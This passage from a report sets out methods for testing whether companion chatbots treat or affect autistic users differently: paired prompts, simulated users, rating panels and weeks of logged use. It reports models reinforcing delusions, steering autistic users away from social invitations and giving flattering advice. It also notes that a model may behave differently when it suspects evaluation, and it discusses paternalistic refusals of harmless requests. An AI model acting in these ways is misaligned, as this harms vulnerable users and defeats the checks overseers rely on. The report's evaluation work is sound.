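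OpenAI's other test of emotional reliance covers users in general. Simulated users, designed to be difficult, have long conversations with the model, and OpenAI reports the percentage of the model's replies that comply with its policies. This measure can hide a serious failure, because a model would still score 98% if it told a lonely person in one of every fifty replies that they don't need friends.

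Tests of emotional reliance are fairly new. OpenAI introduced its first set in October 2025, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that compliance on emotional reliance then rose from 50% to 97% with an update to GPT-5. The percentages come from OpenAI's own automated tests, but they suggest that a developer can change this behaviour quickly after starting to measure it.

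Anthropic includes user well-being in its standard tests. It found that some of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse, and it largely dealt with this by changing the instructions its app gives the model. It describes the results for the later Mythos 5.1 as mixed. Anthropic summarizes both sets of results by subject, such as well-being or bias, not by kind of user.

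The independent evaluator Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. The users were in crisis, with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce's main results compare models, so they don't show whether a model handles an autistic person's crisis as well as anyone else's.

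Teenagers are the best precedent for testing one group separately, and their case also shows that a company's own tests aren't enough. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, no alert arrived. OpenAI's six categories concern what the model writes, so testing against them wouldn't have revealed the missing alerts. Someone outside the company also has to test the finished product.

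### Scoring one answer for different people

Advice to go home and rest can suit one tired worker and not another, but an ordinary safety test would pass it for both. In a user-specific test, the judge also reads a description of the user and decides whether the answer is safe and useful for that person.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers already work partly this way. They set a stricter threshold for emotional reliance than the rules for adults, so an affectionate reply that would be acceptable for an adult user could fail for a 15-year-old.

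OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most evaluations of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. OpenAI worked with over 80 licensed experts to develop a benchmark of more everyday conversations. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted scoring criteria. It represents four kinds of user, including teenagers, adults and carers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October report on two cheaper models, lists MentalHealthBench alongside the under-18 and simulated-user tests.

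Researchers could adapt a benchmark like this by keeping each conversation the same and changing only whether the user is autistic. They could then count the replies that pass for a non-autistic user and fail for an autistic one. The criteria should differ only where a reply would work differently for that person, not just because of the diagnosis. "Maybe reach out to someone soon" may be enough for one user, while another needs to know whom to write to and what to say.

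### Paired prompts

The easiest way to start is to repeat Wohn and colleagues' disclosure experiment on each new model, with the controls it lacked. A developer could use 120 dilemmas about friends, work and dating, each with a stated goal. Each dilemma would have five versions: one with no extra detail, three that add either "I am left-handed", "I am autistic" or "I find noisy places hard", and one with the autism diagnosis in the chatbot's saved memories instead of the message. The model would answer each version ten times, for a total of 6,000 answers. It should be free to write an ordinary reply instead of choosing between two options.

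If the model recommends staying at home much more often to autistic users than to left-handed users with the same goal, the developer can work on the problem before release. Generating and scoring the answers would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most. Working with autistic people to write good dilemmas would cost more, but the developer could reuse the dilemmas.

Most testers reach a model through its developer interface. Transluce found that models weren't generally safer in the companies' own apps, apart from banners offering sources of help, but Anthropic found that its app's safety instructions improved Mythos 5.1's behavior. The app may also be the only place to test saved memories, so both the app and the developer interface are worth testing.

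Paired prompts don't detect harms that don't depend on disclosure. Autistic people who never mention their diagnosis get the same answers as everyone else, but the answers may affect them differently. Some might take "I'll always be here for you" as a promise. Single answers also can't show how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

### Conversations with simulated users

Nguyen and colleagues point out that one supportive reply may be appropriate, while many replies that encourage users to withdraw from other people could deepen over-reliance. Only 9.8% of users' messages in the companion conversations they studied contained any of the behaviours they were looking for. Testers therefore need whole conversations, preferably a series in which the chatbot remembers earlier ones.

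Transluce has published its user profiles and scoring rules, so researchers could add autism to each of the 157 profiles and test one model with both versions. Transluce averaged about four conversations for each pairing of user and model, with about 20 messages in each. At that rate, the comparison would take roughly 1,250 conversations and 25,000 messages, and the computing would probably cost no more than a few thousand dollars. The researchers would also have to write new profiles for everyday loneliness, friendship and work, because Transluce's profiles are about crises.

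This step could detect a model that overlooks distress when a user describes it flatly, or one that gradually becomes more possessive. But the results depend on whether the simulated autistic users resemble real ones. There is little direct evidence about that, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. The models Wohn and colleagues tested steered autistic users away from invitations, and a model that does this may well play an autistic user as someone who hates parties and wants every day to be the same. If the model being tested and the model grading it share this stereotype, the first might advise the user to stay at home and the second might give the conversation a perfect score.

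A timid, literal-minded character would be a poor substitute for real users. The posts that Ma and colleagues collected show that real users are much more varied.

Transluce checked its simulated users and automated judges with human labelling and anonymized information about real conversations. To check simulated autistic users, autistic volunteers could donate their own chats. Autistic readers would then try to tell the real conversations from the simulated ones, and if they could do so easily, the profiles would need more work. Even if all 157 simulated users were believable, they might be too alike, so researchers should also compare how much the real and simulated users vary, such as in how often they mention autism or disagree with the chatbot. Researchers could probably improve the profiles by basing each one on a volunteer's account of their life, in which autism is only one fact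 among many.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. When OpenAI repeated real coding tasks in a simulation, it found signs in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that the model suspected it was being evaluated in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% for the several models that did the original work. Implausible simulated users could cause the same problem in tests of companion models.

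### A panel of autistic and non-autistic people

Only human participants can show whether the same answer affects autistic and non-autistic users differently. In the third step, an independent team could recruit 300 autistic and 300 non-autistic adults, far more autistic participants than a sample of the public would include. Participants would rate replies from the first two steps without knowing which followed a disclosure, and say what they would do after reading them.

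Paying 600 people $20 each for an hour would cost $12,000. With 300 autistic raters, the estimated share who find a reply condescending would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The ratings would also show how much autistic users disagree with each other. If 45% welcomed cautious advice and 40% resented it, no single default would suit them all, and the model should probably ask what they want before advising them.

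Ratings of advice can't show what happens when people follow it. Many people like flattery, and someone might give top marks to advice that would leave them isolated after a year of following it. An online rating task also excludes most people with profound autism. Some could take part with communication aids or a supporter they choose. Parents could answer for others, but researchers should report those answers separately.

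### Weeks of logged use, then a break

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" for a single failure, such as accepting a wrong answer, and "overdependence" for a longer pattern in which AI replaces a person's own judgment and learning. Overdependence takes time to develop, so the last step has to follow people for weeks.

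The 600 volunteers could first use the chatbot as usual for four weeks and let researchers log when they used it. Half of each group, chosen at random, would then stop for two weeks, and everyone would answer questions again two weeks after that. As with Qrobot, taking the system away could reveal effects that are hard to see while people are using it.

Researchers could use short phone surveys during the day to ask participants who they were with and whether they wanted to be. The second question matters because more company isn't always better for someone who finds it exhausting. Researchers could also use the break to check whether participants can still write an ordinary email without help.

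Paying participants $40 a week, as Zhao and colleagues did, would cost $192,000 over eight weeks, and staff might well cost as much again. With 150 autistic people taking the break and 150 continuing as usual, the study would usually detect an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The study would be much too small to measure a crisis that affects one user in a thousand, so companies would still have to investigate individual reports of harm.

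Researchers shouldn't press people who depend heavily on a chatbot to take the break. These people could take part only in the logging, or give up companionship conversations while still using the chatbot for help with messages. The researchers would also need to look for established users. Most of the companion users whose histories Nguyen and colleagues could date had barely started. The median history covered about two and a half hours, and a few histories of many months raised the average to 92 days.

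The model might also be out of date before the study ended. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, then published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The long study would therefore be most useful for testing features that carry over from one version to the next, such as memory or unprompted messages. Developers could run the two automated steps on every release.

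### Diagnosis, traits or patterns of use

Researchers could define the test group by diagnosis, by a measured trait or by how people use the chatbot. If they use diagnosis or a trait, only volunteers have to reveal anything about themselves.

| Grouping | What it is best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or self-identification | Finding out whether a model treats or affects autistic people differently | Includes very different people and misses those who don't know they are autistic |
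| Measured trait, such as difficulty stopping an activity | Explaining why some users do worse | A questionnaire may not work equally well for autistic people |
| Pattern of use, such as returning repeatedly after saying goodnight | Responding while someone is using the chatbot | The pattern has to develop first, and software may mistake a useful aid for dependence |

A score for autistic traits would be a poor guide to who needs help, because Suriano and colleagues' surveys linked those traits only modestly to attachment. Traits still seem more precise than a diagnosis, because a person who struggles to leave a subject may have the same trouble whether or not they are autistic.

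Companies already group users by patterns in their conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Windows Central gives OpenAI's figure for heightened emotional attachment as 0.15%. OpenAI now counts more than a billion weekly users, so the same rate would mean about 1.5 million people with signs of heightened attachment. The company also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Nguyen and colleagues favour this general approach of intervening in response to recurring patterns rather than isolated messages.

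Patterns in a user's conversations are the best basis for responding to that user, since nobody has to disclose a diagnosis. But they can't replace separate tests for each diagnosis, because the software that detects them might work badly for autistic people. A detector developed mainly with non-autistic people's conversations may wrongly classify someone as compulsive for asking the same question every morning or discussing railway timetables for three hours. A developer can check for this error by running the detector on chats from autistic volunteers and asking them whether it was right.

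### The case for separate tests

Nobody has shown that companion chatbots harm autistic people more than others, partly because so few researchers have studied the question. But there is good evidence that six models gave different advice when users disclosed autism, a difference that an average over all users would have hidden. Developers can test for such differences cheaply before anyone relies on the product, so the first two steps are justified for every major release. The other two cost more and are easier to justify for products that people use for companionship.

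Autistic people differ widely, but that doesn't justify including them only in an average across all users, who vary even more. OpenAI tests under-18s as a group, although a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old also differ a great deal. The variety among autistic people is a good reason to report how many did better or worse, as well as their average. Researchers should also recruit enough people who live alone, have an intellectual disability or also have ADHD. The same variety is a strong argument against testing with one standard simulated "autistic user".

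Many autistic adults have no diagnosis, and others keep theirs private. A company can still test its models by recruiting volunteers, without knowing which of its customers are autistic. Researchers can include people who identify themselves as autistic, record who has a formal diagnosis and check whether results differ between the two groups. Privacy concerns will still affect who volunteers, since someone who lost a job after disclosing their autism may stay away. Some of these people might take part if an outside team ran the tests and never gave the company names or diagnoses.

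Paternalism is a more serious danger. A company that found a higher risk among autistic users could stop them from having romantic or long conversations, then report a better safety score if the test counted only harmful replies. OpenAI and Anthropic already check how often their models refuse harmless requests. They could do the same for autistic users and count lost help as a harm. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly treat ignoring useful AI help as a failure, the opposite of relying on it too much. Before testing, a company should also promise not to restrict anyone because of a diagnosis.

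If autistic people get separate tests, people with ADHD, dyslexia, depression, hearing loss or several of these conditions can reasonably ask for them too. Running the eight-week study with 20 groups of 300 people and one shared comparison group would cost about $2 million in payments alone. A large company could afford that, but the maker of a small companion app probably couldn't. To keep the cost down, developers could run the automated steps for many groups and continue only with those in which a difference appears twice. These steps would miss some harms that don't depend on disclosure, so complaints and users' own accounts should also be enough to justify a panel.

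The small number of autistic users isn't a good reason not to test models separately for them. OpenAI developed tests for emergencies that it estimated affected 0.07% of weekly users. If autistic people make up 1% of users, they outnumber that group about 14 to 1, though most are in far less danger.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Transluce and OpenAI both worked with clinicians to decide what counts as a good response. That is sensible for responses to suicidal thoughts, but clinicians have no special authority to say whether an autistic woman uses ChatGPT too much for her emails.

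Autistic people should choose which outcomes to measure before anyone sees the results. They might count less time with others as a harm only if the person wanted that time. They might regard being unable to write to a colleague when the chatbot is down as a serious loss of skill, or as no worse than being without one's glasses. They should also be able to add outcomes developers would probably miss, such as exhaustion after following a chatbot's advice on how to seem normal. They should help write the simulated users too, and say whether they accept software that searches conversations for warning signs.

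The panel's preferences can't settle every question. A chatbot that encourages a few people to harm themselves is unacceptable even if most of the panel approves of it, and statisticians should decide the sample size. The panel will disagree about much else, as Wohn and colleagues' 11 participants did about cautious advice. The developer can then offer a choice and publish both views. The developer should pay panel members and include people who disliked the product or stopped using it. Three enthusiastic advisers who write fluently would be easier to work with but would miss many problems.

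### What a developer can do with a bad result

Suppose a model advises 70% of autistic users and 30% of left-handed users to decline an invitation, even though they all say they want friends at work. The developer could train the model to give more weight to the user's goal than to the diagnosis, and to ask about the goal when it isn't clear. This would also help non-autistic users, and nobody would have to disclose anything new.

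Changing the model's standing instructions is faster, as Anthropic's response to its self-harm results shows. But new instructions can go too far, as Gupta and Buryi's instructions against masking did. So a developer needs to repeat the tests after each change and have autistic people read the new replies.

Other problems come from the product's features rather than its advice. If autistic users sleep less because a companion sends messages after they say goodnight, the company can turn those messages off for everyone, or at least make them optional. It could also let anyone ask for literal wording or less praise without giving a reason. A company that knew about the lost sleep and kept the messages on might face legal trouble under the EU's ban on exploiting a disability.

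Companies shouldn't try to work out which users are autistic from their conversations, although OpenAI already predicts which users are under 18. If 1% of users are autistic, and a detector identified 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, only about 15% of the people it flagged would be autistic. The others would get a service adjusted for autistic users, and the autistic users it identified would lose control of who knows about their diagnosis.

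When a problem found in testing has no good fix, the company can hold the feature back or show users the test result before they turn it on. For example, a warning that a fifth of autistic testers slept worse with nightly companion chats would be more useful than a general notice about healthy use. Users could then judge the risk based on how well they sleep and what else they would be doing at night.
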